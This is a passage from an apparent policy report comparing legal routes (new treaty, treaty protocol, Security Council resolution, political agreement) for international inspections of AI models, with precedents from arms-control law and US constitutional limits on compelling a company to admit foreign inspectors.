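None of these powers would automatically pass to a new AI inspectorate. The cartel rules apply only to competition cases, and the AI Act gives the power to examine AI models to the Commission. But the EU could let the inspectorate's staff accompany its own. Military models would remain a matter for each member country, so France, for example, would have to decide for itself whether to open a defence laboratory to inspectors.

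### Four ways to write the agreement

Negotiators could choose among several legal forms, and the quickest are the least able to overcome a company's refusal.

| Form | Who must consent | How fast it could take effect | Could it compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | Every country that joins; in the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting | Probably several years | Yes, after each country passes the necessary laws |
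| Protocol or amendment to an existing treaty | The countries that accept it, under the old treaty's rules | Several years, sometimes more than ten | Yes, on the same condition |
| Security Council resolution | Nine of the Council's 15 members, with no veto | Months, plus time for national laws | It could bind governments, which would then have to compel companies |
| Political agreement | The leaders who make it | Days or weeks | No |

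A new treaty could set rules specific to AI on model weights, exports and secrets, but it would take a long time. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention almost six years before it passed the law that let inspectors in. The president could seek a majority in both houses of Congress instead of two-thirds of the Senate, as Richard Nixon did for a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. One act could then approve the agreement and create the warrant procedure.

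A protocol to an existing treaty can still take years, even though the members and the organisation are already in place. The United States signed its Additional Protocol with the IAEA in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009. Amending the CWC could be even harder. A single negative vote at an amendment conference can defeat a proposal, and the U.S. Senate (1997) requires the American delegate to vote either for or against. Any amendment must then go back to the Senate. A separate protocol would avoid the single-country veto, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

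The Security Council can move much faster. President George W. Bush proposed what became Resolution 1540 in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2003, and the Council adopted it on 28 April 2004. The five permanent members spent months on the draft before showing it to the other ten, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*. The Council could make the rules binding because it had declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace, as Chatham House explains.

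Resolution 1540, however, would not have given inspectors access to our company. It requires states to adopt "appropriate effective laws" against the spread of these weapons to terrorists, "in accordance with their national procedures" (UN Security Council, *Resolution 1540*, 2004). The Council set up a committee to follow their progress but gave it no inspectors. A similar resolution on AI could require every government to have its developers' models audited, and leave each to decide how. The Council can go further, as it did when it ordered Iraq to admit weapons inspectors in 1991. But Iraq had just lost a war and had no veto. The United States and China could each block a resolution that sent inspectors to their own companies, and even if the United States voted for one, Congress would still have to pass a law providing for the warrants.

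A political agreement could start almost at once. Trump and Xi could announce, without a vote in either country's legislature, that each country would invite the other's experts to test some of its models. The Fourth Amendment would not be an obstacle if the companies consented, and the Commerce Department could issue the export licences. This could work well for a first exchange between willing companies, but it could end as soon as either leader changed his mind.

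The company in San Francisco could refuse such an agreement. When the president issued his June 2026 order on testing frontier models, Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have made licensing compulsory without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress. The same reasoning applies to compulsory foreign inspections. Officials might still pressure the company by threatening an export order like the one Anthropic received. The threat could persuade it to admit inspectors, but Commerce would then be using a power over exports to force a company to share its technology with foreigners, and the company would have a strong case in court.
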